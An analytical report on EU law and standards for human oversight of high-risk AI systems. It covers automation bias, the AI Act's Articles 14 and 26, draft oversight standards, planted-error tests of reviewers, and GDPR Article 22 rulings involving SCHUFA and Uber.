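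A regulator could reasonably decide that an overseer with no time to read lacks adequate support. The employer's best defence would be that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources, but the text links this freedom to carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The employer seems free to decide how to implement those measures, and it would be odd if it were also free to make them impossible.

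Making overrides harder raises a similar problem. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case labelled mandatory. Under Article 26, one could argue that such a worker lacks the necessary authority, or that the supervisor is the real overseer. If the supervisor is the overseer, she also needs the competence and information to oversee the tool, and her own screen designed for that. Requiring a written reason for an override is easier to defend, because the recruiter can still override the tool without anyone's approval. Neither article distinguishes a requirement that makes her think from one that discourages her from overriding.

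### Who has to deal with automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act assigns responsibility for automation bias to the wrong organisation, or at least to only one of the two that cause it. Article 14, which addresses providers, contains the duty to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises at the deployer, where the overseer works. Its suspected causes include tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability and the social environment, as well as the interface. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but it can't send the recruiter home when she is tired or give her a second day to review the 300 applications.

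Laux and Ruschemeier trace the mismatch to European product safety law, which the Act builds on and which focuses on whoever makes the product. The legislative history explains little more. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already mentioned automation bias. In an opinion, the European Parliament referred to experiments on the subject and asked for safety by design and appropriate training, but the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the final Act, don't include this explanation. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

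Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty on automation bias as a simple notification. A provider could write a paragraph about the bias and the employer could forward it, while the recruiter still spends 84 seconds on each file. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 demands effective oversight. In their view, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely, and could face a substantial fine if they don't.

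Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that, under this reading, a provider that fears a fine for automation bias has a reason to design screens that make overseers doubt the system too readily. The extra mistakes would harm the employer and the people whose correct results the overseer overturned. In signal detection terms, the provider would be lowering the overseer's threshold, which more than doubled the number of errors in the 1,000-case example. Article 14 does not mention any opposite bias, such as the tendency to distrust an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a quiet transfer of power to machines, but I doubt that this would comfort someone who lost an interview because of a needless override.

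Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that Article 26 already closes part of the gap. If automation bias is important enough to be named in the Act, the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should include measures against it, as far as the deployer controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, which is weaker than saying that the text requires it.

The provider could also set a minimum review time in the instructions for use, since the deployer must take steps to use the system as instructed. If the instructions said that recruiters need at least five minutes per application, the employer would have to plan 25 hours for its 300 applications, or more than three and a half of the recruiter's seven-hour days. In theory this is a good solution, because the provider knows the tool and can set limits for the employer, who controls the timetable.

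But employers buy ranking tools to save time, so a provider that demanded 25 hours would lose customers to a competitor with a vaguer manual. The route works only if something pushes all providers to write such limits. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's harmonised standards, which are mostly still in development, to do this by referring to the latest research on how people work with AI. Even then, it would be hard to prove that automation bias had caused a particular mistake.

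### Adding a human doesn't remove the duties

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, reject the argument that a tool isn't high-risk if it only advises and a person makes the decision. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose or the field it serves, so it has no effect on whether the system falls into one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive fields such as hiring, credit and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must supply human oversight, and doing so doesn't exempt them from the Act's other requirements.

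The Act exempts some systems in these fields, such as tools that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment or improve the result of finished human work. The human's role can help show that a tool is limited to such tasks, but according to the draft, providers can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Sorting school applications by grade level could qualify. Scoring or ranking them would probably be more than a procedural task, and making a specific recommendation is more than preparation. No exemption covers a tool that profiles people, for instance by predicting how well they will perform at work.

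Screen B is therefore as high-risk as Screen A. The Act exempts tools that compare finished human decisions with earlier patterns, but only if they don't propose a new assessment of the applicant. The ranking tool does propose one, and it also profiles her, so its provider couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that the score only checks a judgement the recruiter has already made. Splitting the product into a harmless document reader and a separate scoring module wouldn't avoid the high-risk classification, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system if it influences the decision.

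For tools that qualify for the pattern exemption, a human must still properly review any discrepancy before it influences the earlier decision. Under the draft, this review must be meaningful and comprehensive and consider what the first assessor took into account. The tool should also provide information about the discrepancy as well as flag it. This is more specific about the overseer's screen than much of Article 14, even though these tools are exempt from it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in protection here, because automation bias can affect a reviewer whether or not her tool is officially high-risk. Providers also assess their own exemptions, and no authority checks these assessments before the product goes on sale. However, providers must document the assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see their reasoning.

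Legal 500's briefing *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) reports that the consultation on these guidelines closed in July and that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

They also cover only classification. In the draft, the European Commission promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Under the amended Act, that guidance is expected to cover Articles 14 and 26, but there is no deadline for it. The Commission doesn't appear to have published it as of early December 2026. For now, a designer who wants to know whether Screen A is legal has little to rely on besides the text of the Act.

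### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The new dates apply even if the standards are late again.

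The amendment takes machinery out of the direct reach of Article 14 and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's "stop" button provision will therefore no longer apply directly to machinery, the product it suits best, but will still apply to hiring tools. The Commission must reflect Article 14 in the machinery rules but not Article 26, so a factory's duty to choose competent overseers will have to come from other law.

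The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment explains that this test concerns the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of the ranking tool in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The exemption also covers deployers, so an employer that buys one of those copies wouldn't have to meet Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

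This gives providers a financial reason to keep a bad interface like Screen A. Replacing it with Screen B in 2028 might count as a significant change, and the provider would then have to comply with all the rules for high-risk systems.

### Loophole or excessive burden?

Critics objected to the amendment's treatment of existing systems before it was final. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole" and warned that it encourages companies to launch their riskiest products early (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of a hiring tool, which could stay outside the Act indefinitely if it was on the market before December 2027. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected some companies to rush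 products out to avoid the cost of compliance.

How much this loophole matters depends on what counts as a "significant" change. AI products change quickly, and a provider that replaces the underlying model every few months may find it hard to claim that the design is the same. The loophole probably matters most for products that sell steadily and rarely need updates, which could well include simple scoring tools. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to old systems.

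Others think the Act is too strict. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Soares also reports that many industry groups object to a second layer of rules for products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws. The EU conceded in the amendment that compliance was more burdensome than it had expected.

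Raposo's criticism has some merit on oversight, because the amendment delayed the main duties without making them lighter or clearer. It is harder to judge whether the duties are excessive, because a small company can't tell from the text how much compliance will cost. If a banner and an organisational chart are enough, the cost is close to zero. But if the oversight has to work, the provider may need to test its screens on real recruiters, and the employer may need to pay for 25 hours of reading instead of seven.

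## Can standards and tests make effective oversight checkable?

If oversight has to work, someone must decide how to measure it and what result is good enough. Article 14 specifies neither, and the EU leaves these details largely to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that experts write at the European Commission's request. The provider of the ranking tool could use a good standard to determine whether Screen A is acceptable, or at least to learn how to find out.

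### How a standard gains legal effect

The Commission begins the process with a request that sets out the legal requirements the standard should cover. For the AI Act, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. In their joint committee, JTC 21, experts from industry, academia and wider society write the text. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft anything. National standards bodies then comment and vote on the draft in a stage called the public enquiry.

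After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission reviews it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has pointed out that the Commission must verify that a standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission may cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal only after verifying this.

That citation gives the standard its legal effect. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still find a breach, but they then bear the burden of proof, according to the European Commission's FAQ on standards. An annex to each standard shows how far the presumption extends by mapping the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act.

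If a cited harmonised standard required only a one-page notice about automation bias, the provider could ship Screen A with the notice, and a regulator would have to prove that the oversight was ineffective. If the standard instead required a test with recruiters, the provider would have to run one or give up the presumption of conformity and show compliance another way. The standard's wording matters more for hiring tools because the Act lets their providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body examines the screen before it goes on sale.

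The presumption covers the design of the system and doesn't extend to the employer's duties under Article 26. A standard can therefore address the recruiter's 84 seconds per application only if it requires the provider to specify how much time she needs.

### The European draft on human oversight

The EU doesn't yet have a harmonised standard on human oversight. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) reported that oversight still shared a draft with logging and transparency. The drafting committee later split that draft. Part 1 now covers only logging, and human oversight has its own document, prEN 18229-3.

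The German standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC don't appear to have announced the enquiry's result by early December. For now, following the draft gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

An unfavourable vote wouldn't necessarily cause a long delay. The draft standard on quality management for AI providers failed its enquiry in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. CEN and CENELEC adopted it less than six months later, on 12 July (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). At a similar pace, the oversight standard could be ready in spring 2027, giving the Commission some months to review it before the duties for hiring tools start in December.

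To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that an AI standard with a positive enquiry could skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. If the measure applies to prEN 18229-3, however, a weakness that a commenter spotted in September could still be in the first published edition.

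DIN sells the full draft but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) show which subjects the draft covers but not what it requires. These subjects go well beyond the wording of Article 14.

#### Time and workload

One heading is "Reaction timeframe". The time available to react varies between systems. A recruiter may have 48 hours to step in before a tool sends out rejections, while someone supervising a factory robot may have less than a second. A separate clause covers systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

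Another heading in the draft standard is "Overload and conflict". This is encouraging, because Articles 14 and 26 barely address overload. But a clause with this title could either set a maximum number of cases per hour or only tell providers to consider overload, and a maximum would help the recruiter much more.

The draft also covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, with a clause on "limitations on residual risk". A strict limit could stop the provider of Screen A from addressing the problem only with a line in the manual. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page about the draft by the British standards body BSI, the text is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It will therefore affect an employer that only uses the tool mostly through the instructions the employer receives.

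VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary from a German organisation that also sells advice on the subject, expected the earlier joint draft to cover the contents of those instructions, including organisational measures and the competence that overseers need. If the final standard keeps this, an inspector could compare the recruiter's training with a written requirement instead of debating what "necessary competence" means.

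#### Three ways to watch a system

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the hiring example, a compliance officer might review last month's rejections, a recruiter might open a file when the screen warns that the tool couldn't read the education field, or the recruiter might look at every score as it appears.

Each of these can miss the accountant. A monthly review may find her only after someone else has the job, although it is also the best chance of discovering that everyone with a foreign diploma loses ten points. An alert helps only if the tool detects that it has failed to read the diploma. Continuous monitoring covers her file in principle, but a recruiter with 300 applications a day may not properly examine it.

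#### The controls

There are separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. This is useful because a screen can offer one of these options without another. The recruiter might be able to ignore the 31 or replace it with her own rating, but not reopen the accountant's file once the rejection has gone out.

These functions are also the easiest part of oversight to check. An inspector can test them without studying recruiters, by rejecting a fictitious applicant in the tool, trying to reverse the rejection and counting the clicks.

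#### Two reviewers for a face match

For remote biometric identification, the draft has clauses on preventing the use of unreviewed matches, on the review process and its interface, on the reviewers' competence, and on their independence, which determines how much the second reviewer adds.

Planted false matches would show whether this is true in practice. If both reviewers approved the same 30% of them, their mistakes would clearly be related, and the second reviewer would catch only a quarter of what the first one missed. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second wouldn't fix this if both were deferring to the software.

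#### Testing for automation bias

The most promising heading may be "Testing for automation bias", which has its own clause next to one on awareness. It suggests that the committee has looked beyond the simple notification that Laux and Ruschemeier feared. However, both clauses start on page 21 of the draft, as does the following one on interpreting outputs, so the clause on testing is less than a page long. That is too short to set out a detailed method, though the clause could refer to one elsewhere.

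### Advice from Spain and from ISO

Providers that don't want to wait for European standards can use guidance from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guidance isn't binding, and the agency plans to update it as the standards develop. To address automation bias, AESIA recommends training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice them.

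One of its examples is an insulin pump. The system identifies abnormal blood values but then proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to recognise the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose. The deployer runs such tests before the system goes live and also uses them for training. AESIA wants the mode available only in test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real error.

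The guideline is weaker on what to do with the results. It lists 32 kinds of documentation that could help to show compliance, mostly manuals, requirements and descriptions of governance. One is a manual for the forced-error mode, but none is a record of how many planted errors people caught, so a provider could produce all 32 without anyone ever switching the mode on.

AESIA also usually recommends having a person validate every action of a high-risk system, and advises against relying on intervention afterwards. This makes sense for an insulin dose, because it can't be undone. For the ranking tool, it would have the recruiter validate all 300 applications, which is no safeguard if she approves them without reading them. More usefully, AESIA wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. An employer could use those records to calculate an override rate,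 but not to tell whether the overrides were right.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42105 has a wider scope. According to ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, it applies to all types of organisations throughout an AI system's life, so it can address the employer as well as the provider. By mid-2026 it was in the last stages before publication.

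ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance, but a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. European bodies can adopt an international standard as a European one, but adoption alone doesn't create the presumption. For quality management, the Commission decided that the existing ISO standard didn't match the Act's requirements and asked for a new one. A multinational employer might still find ISO/IEC 42105 useful for running its oversight the same way in several countries.

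### Checklists and tests of people

Langer and colleagues (2025) describe two ways an auditor could check compliance with Article 14. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, the auditor watches overseers work with the system for a set time and measures whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and correct the outputs accurately.

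A checklist is cheap, and a small company can complete one without hiring a psychologist. Different auditors also have a fair chance of reaching the same answer. But an auditor could always add another item on the overseer's skills, the length of her shift or the wording of a warning. An employer could also satisfy every item while its recruiters accept every score the system produces.

A thorough checklist can be long. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit for AI recruitment. They worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's main requirements for providers into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Some of the questions would have helped the accountant, such as which patterns in the outputs the provider treats as signs of risk. The researchers give the example of a tool that systematically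 rejects people from certain linguistic backgrounds.

Another question is what information and tools help overseers interpret a score. Punzi and colleagues want recruiters to be able to spot errors and override them, but they suggest the output of an explanation technique as evidence. A provider could supply a sample explanation without showing that any recruiter has ever found a mistake with one. This is a substantial gap, because explanations have often led people to accept wrong answers. The researchers leave empirical evaluation for later work.

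They also found that many providers may be unable to answer the questions properly. A company that builds its ranking tool on another firm's closed language model often doesn't know how that model was trained or why it gives a particular score. A test of recruiters avoids this difficulty because it measures whether they catch wrong scores, which doesn't require anyone to know how the model produced them.

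Langer and colleagues point out that designing and interpreting tests takes expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that results from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, because a new version of the model may make different mistakes and a new team of recruiters may catch fewer mistakes.

Without any concrete standard, however, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. An employer whose oversight had failed could always argue that it had chosen the best available option. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. That is sensible, but an employer that met every item on the checklist would never be tested, even if its recruiters were inattentive. Employers would find it harder to avoid tests carried out at random.

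### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Automation bias is harder for a regulator to prove than a missing button, because the AI Act refers to awareness, which is a state of mind. Courts do establish states of mind, such as criminal intent, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely show that automation bias influenced it. When the recruiter rejects the accountant, she may have deferred to the system's output of 31, misjudged the diploma or preferred somebody else.

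Many decisions can reveal a pattern if someone knows which of them were wrong. But a contested hiring decision or a court case may have no correct answer to check against, so an investigator who sees that a recruiter agreed with the tool 98% of the time can't tell whether she deferred to it or the tool was good.

Re-enacting the decisions as an experiment would help, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect the cost to be prohibitive in most legal disputes. A standard psychological test for automation bias would be cheaper, but none exists yet for legal use. They also note that psychologists still disagree about what the best-known test of unconscious racial bias predicts.

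The remaining option is expert witnesses, who could examine the training material, the screen and the time stamps on each decision. Time stamps can be strong evidence in an extreme case, such as 1.2 seconds per file, because nobody can read a file that quickly, whether or not the decision was right. At 84 seconds per application, they would be much weaker evidence, because some files take a minute to judge and others take ten.

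Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the EU's top court to look closely at who the experts are and to give more weight to research that is independent of industry. A favourable test that a provider commissions of its own interface may therefore carry less weight in court. Laux and Ruschemeier see testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of the bias's causes and remedies that psychologists have verified against current research.

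Planted errors can be used even when the correct answer is otherwise missing, because the tester knows which scores are wrong. But they don't isolate automation bias on their own. If recruiters reject 40% of the qualified applicants the tester has given low scores, they might have rejected some of those applicants without any score. To find out how many, the tester has to give similar recruiters the same files with no score. If they reject only 15%, the score accounts for the other 25 percentage points. Detecting an effect this large takes relatively few files, about 50 per condition in the simplest case.

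### How many planted errors does a test need?

To estimate its recruiters' hit rate, the employer could collect applications on which several experts agree, make some of the scores clearly wrong, and mix these files with correctly scored ones.

The number of wrong scores it needs depends on the expected hit rate, p, and on the margin of error it will accept, m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 - p) / m²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual confidence level of 95%. For a hit rate of about 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the employer needs 246 wrong scores. Waiting for real mistakes instead would take 4,920 live applications if the tool was wrong 5% of the time. Experts would then have to check all of them to find the wrong scores. At five minutes per file, the recruiters' own reading would take 410 hours.

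Comparing two screens requires a different calculation. Suppose recruiters catch 60% of wrong scores on Screen A and 75% on Screen B. A test needs about 150 wrong scores on each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference and only a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists.

| Purpose of the test | Wrong scores needed | Live cases needed if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate an 80% hit rate to within 10 points | 62 | 1,240 |
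| Estimate an 80% hit rate to within 5 points | 246 | 4,920 |
| Tell a hit rate of 60% from one of 75% | About 150 per screen | About 3,000 per screen |
| Estimate 80% to within 5 points, with 25 wrong scores per recruiter | About 840 | About 16,800 |

The first three rows assume that every judgement is independent. But one recruiter judges many files, and a careless one will miss errors repeatedly. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (k - 1)r, where k is the number of wrong scores each person sees and r measures how alike one person's judgements are. With 25 wrong scores per recruiter and a modest r of 0.1, the sample has to be 3.4 times as large. The employer would need 34 recruiters, which most employers don't have.

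If every recruiter uses both screens, a comparison can recover some of that loss, because differences between people largely cancel out. The test then needs different files for each screen, or a long enough gap for people to forget them. A small employer with three recruiters could also choose to test only how those three perform. The correction then matters much less, but the employer can't apply the result to whoever replaces them.

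Besides the hit rate, the test needs to measure how often recruiters reject correct scores. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and recruiters catch 80% of its mistakes, they reduce the total number of errors only if they reject fewer than about 4.2% of correct scores. Suppose the test includes 246 correct scores and the recruiters reject 4% of them. Given the margin of error, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 1.6% to 6.4%, so the employer still doesn't know whether its recruiters reduce errors overall. Narrowing the margin to plus or minus one percentage point takes about 1,475 correct scores, six times the number of planted errors, and brings the reading time to more than 140 hours.

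Much smaller tests can still expose rubber-stamping. If a recruiter caught 30% of wrong scores, the chance that she would miss ten planted errors in a row would be less than 3%. Missing all ten is therefore good evidence that she catches very few. An inspector could run this test in an afternoon, and Cigna would have done badly on it. The test can't show that oversight is good, because a reviewer who catches eight out of ten errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

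### Planted errors change what they measure

People look harder when they expect to find something, so they miss a target more often when it is rare. Researchers who study visual search call this the prevalence effect. A recruiter taking a test in which half of the scores are wrong will soon become suspicious of all of them. Her hit rate and false alarm rate will both rise, so the employer can't use either to judge how she performs in normal work, when 5% of scores are wrong. Even the test with 1,475 correct scores has nearly three times the normal share of errors.

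The employer can avoid this by planting errors in her daily work at a low rate. Six fictitious applicants among every 300 real ones would hardly stand out, but at six per round, the employer would need 41 rounds of hiring to reach 246 fictitious applicants. The provider could instead pool the results of one round at 41 employers. This would give a useful average for the screen, but it might hide the results of the one employer whose recruiters have 84 seconds per file.

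AESIA has good reason to reject planting errors in an insulin pump during live use, because a missed error could injure a patient. Its objection is weaker for hiring, where wrongly rejecting a fictitious applicant harms nobody as long as the employer removes the file before it affects the ranking of real applicants. A blanket ban on live testing would protect patients but also prevent the most realistic test of recruiters.

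Planting errors permanently could even improve oversight by giving the recruiter a reason to stay alert and letting her learn from the mistakes she missed. But the measured hit rate would apply only while the planting continued, and only to mistakes that somebody had thought of. If the tester plants unread diplomas and the tool's real weakness is unusual job titles, a recruiter may pass the test by checking only the education field.

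### Should an agency have to prove that oversight works?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green proposes going further than testing oversight that is already in place. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and provide empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

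Green's proposal reverses the burden of proof that a harmonised standard creates. A provider that follows a cited standard can sell its tool until a regulator shows that something is wrong, whereas under Green's proposal an agency can't use an algorithm until it has shown that at least one oversight arrangement works.

The obvious objection is that a test with dozens of participants and a panel of experts could be expensive and take months, and a small town might give up on a tool that would have helped its residents. The expense looks more reasonable for a system as large as Allegheny County's child abuse hotline, where needlessly investigating a family or missing a case of abuse can do lasting harm. A rule could require full tests for systems of that size and let smaller agencies rely on tests by the provider or by a group of similar agencies.

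Sharing tests raises the second objection, that results may not transfer. A county whose hotline staff are new or can't open the original records shouldn't assume its staff would override as many mistaken labels as Allegheny's workers did. Even within one agency, a trial before launch can't show how people will behave after a year of mostly correct recommendations. An agency that proves its oversight works before adopting a system would therefore still need to test it regularly afterwards, which adds to the cost.

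An agency could also object that nobody demands such proof of the unaided officials it employs now. If unaided officials make more mistakes than officials with the tool, a failed oversight test would keep the worse process in place. The fair comparison is with the agency's current decisions, so the trial should include a group of officials who work without the algorithm. This makes the test even more expensive, but it would also show whether the tool is worth buying.

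Providers could solve part of the transfer problem by testing their screens at different workloads. The provider of the ranking tool might find that recruiters catch 75% of wrong scores when they have five minutes per application and 40% when they have 84 seconds. If the instructions for use included both figures, an employer that scheduled 300 applications for one day could no longer claim that it had no way of knowing recruiters would miss more wrong scores at that pace.

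## How do courts and regulators decide whether human involvement is real?

An employer that never tested its recruiters may still have to prove, after a rejection, that one of them really made the decision. In the EU, this question arises mainly under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's explanatory notes give online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so the accountant's rejection would qualify if no human was involved.

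Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. An employer without any of these grounds needs a human in the decision, and it spends least if that person only clicks "accept".

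Europe's data protection authorities rejected that solution in joint guidelines in 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), repeats their test, which lawyers call meaningful human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. Someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result doesn't meet the test.

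### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. OQ asked SCHUFA what information it had about her. It told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

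The EU's top court, the CJEU, rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases.

The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't because it didn't have the information. They also made clear that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covered it, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

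In a document published by the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch government concluded that a decision is automated if its outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human takes the final step.

Suppose the employer rejects nearly every applicant who scores below 40 on the ranking tool. The accountant could argue that her score of 31 was the decision and that the recruiter's click only carried it out. The employer could reasonably reply that the recruiter, unlike the bank, can check the score against the underlying application, and that she may agree with the tool so often because it is usually right. The Court gave no percentage at which a decision-maker draws "strongly" on a score, and its test concerns how much the decision-maker depends on the score, whether or not the score is correct.

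SCHUFA was also a separate business from the lenders that used its scores. A software company that scored applicants itself and sold the results to employers would be in much the same position. It is less certain how the judgment applies to an employer that runs the tool itself, because the same organisation holds the score and makes the decision, so it can't send the applicant elsewhere for an explanation.

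An algorithm that only chooses whom a person should look at is easier to defend. In advice from October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted that public bodies may automatically select cases for checks without a specific law authorising this. They must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassess it periodically, and have a person meaningfully judge each selected case. This approach protects the people the algorithm selects, but in hiring, an applicant at the bottom of a sorted list is harmed because nobody selects her.

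### What Uber could not show

In 2021 a court in Amsterdam found that there was meaningful human intervention in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. The court accepted Uber's explanation that when its software flagged possible fraud by a driver, a specialised team in Kraków investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed the account.

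The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reviewed the same arrangement in April 2023 and disagreed. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver and talked to them before deciding. The trade publication TaxiPoint adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

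The lower court had accepted a description of the process, but the appeal judges wanted evidence that it worked as described. Uber lost despite the rule that two people must agree. The burden of proof was decisive because the drivers could not see what happened in Kraków. The GDPR requires the organisation that controls the data to show that it complies.

If the accountant brought a similar case, the employer would want to show who reviewed her application, what the reviewer knew about foreign diplomas, how long the review took, and how often the reviewer had invited applicants with low scores. Screen B's record of the reviewer's first view would help, so an employer worried about litigation has some reason to buy Screen B, although no court has required it.

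The companion ruling against Ola, another ride-hailing company, concerned background calculations, including a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court treated this score as automated decision-making too. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Ljubiša Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings against both companies, explains that the court ordered them to disclose the factors behind such decisions and their approximate weights, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets could justify withholding some details, but not everything.

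However, the court limited this right to fully automated decisions, so a driver who wanted to know how the algorithm had treated him first had to show that the human review was not real. Metikoš objected that an algorithm can be crucial even when a human makes the final decision, and noted that the Austrian data protection authority had ordered disclosure in such a case. The SCHUFA judgment, eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, partly answered his objection by treating an influential score as a decision in itself.

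Uber did not immediately give the drivers the explanation they had won. In October 2023, a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on the company for not doing what the appeal court had ordered, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions.

### A reviewer who arrives after the block

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million over a different set of cases, from 2018 to 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

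Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that it never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which are a large part of the case.

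If the courts uphold the fine, later human review won't make the original block any less automated. The authority treated even a temporary block as a decision with serious effects, because the driver couldn't earn through Uber while it lasted. The same reasoning would apply to a hiring tool that rejected the accountant immediately and sent her file to a recruiter a week later, particularly if someone else had the job by then.

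### What regulators look for

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has also written the most detailed guidance on organising human involvement. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, divides the subject into people, technology and design, process, and governance, with separate headings for the interface, the order of the data, routine, workload and authority. The difference between Screen A and Screen B is therefore relevant to Article 22 as well as to the AI Act.

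Several of the draft's examples concern information the algorithm lacks. A warehouse system marks an employee as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but a person can see that he had a dentist's appointment. An empty address field may look suspicious until somebody realises that the address is protected. Under the draft, it therefore matters whether assessors, its word for overseers, can obtain more information than the algorithm has and correct its data. If assessors cannot decide what else is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

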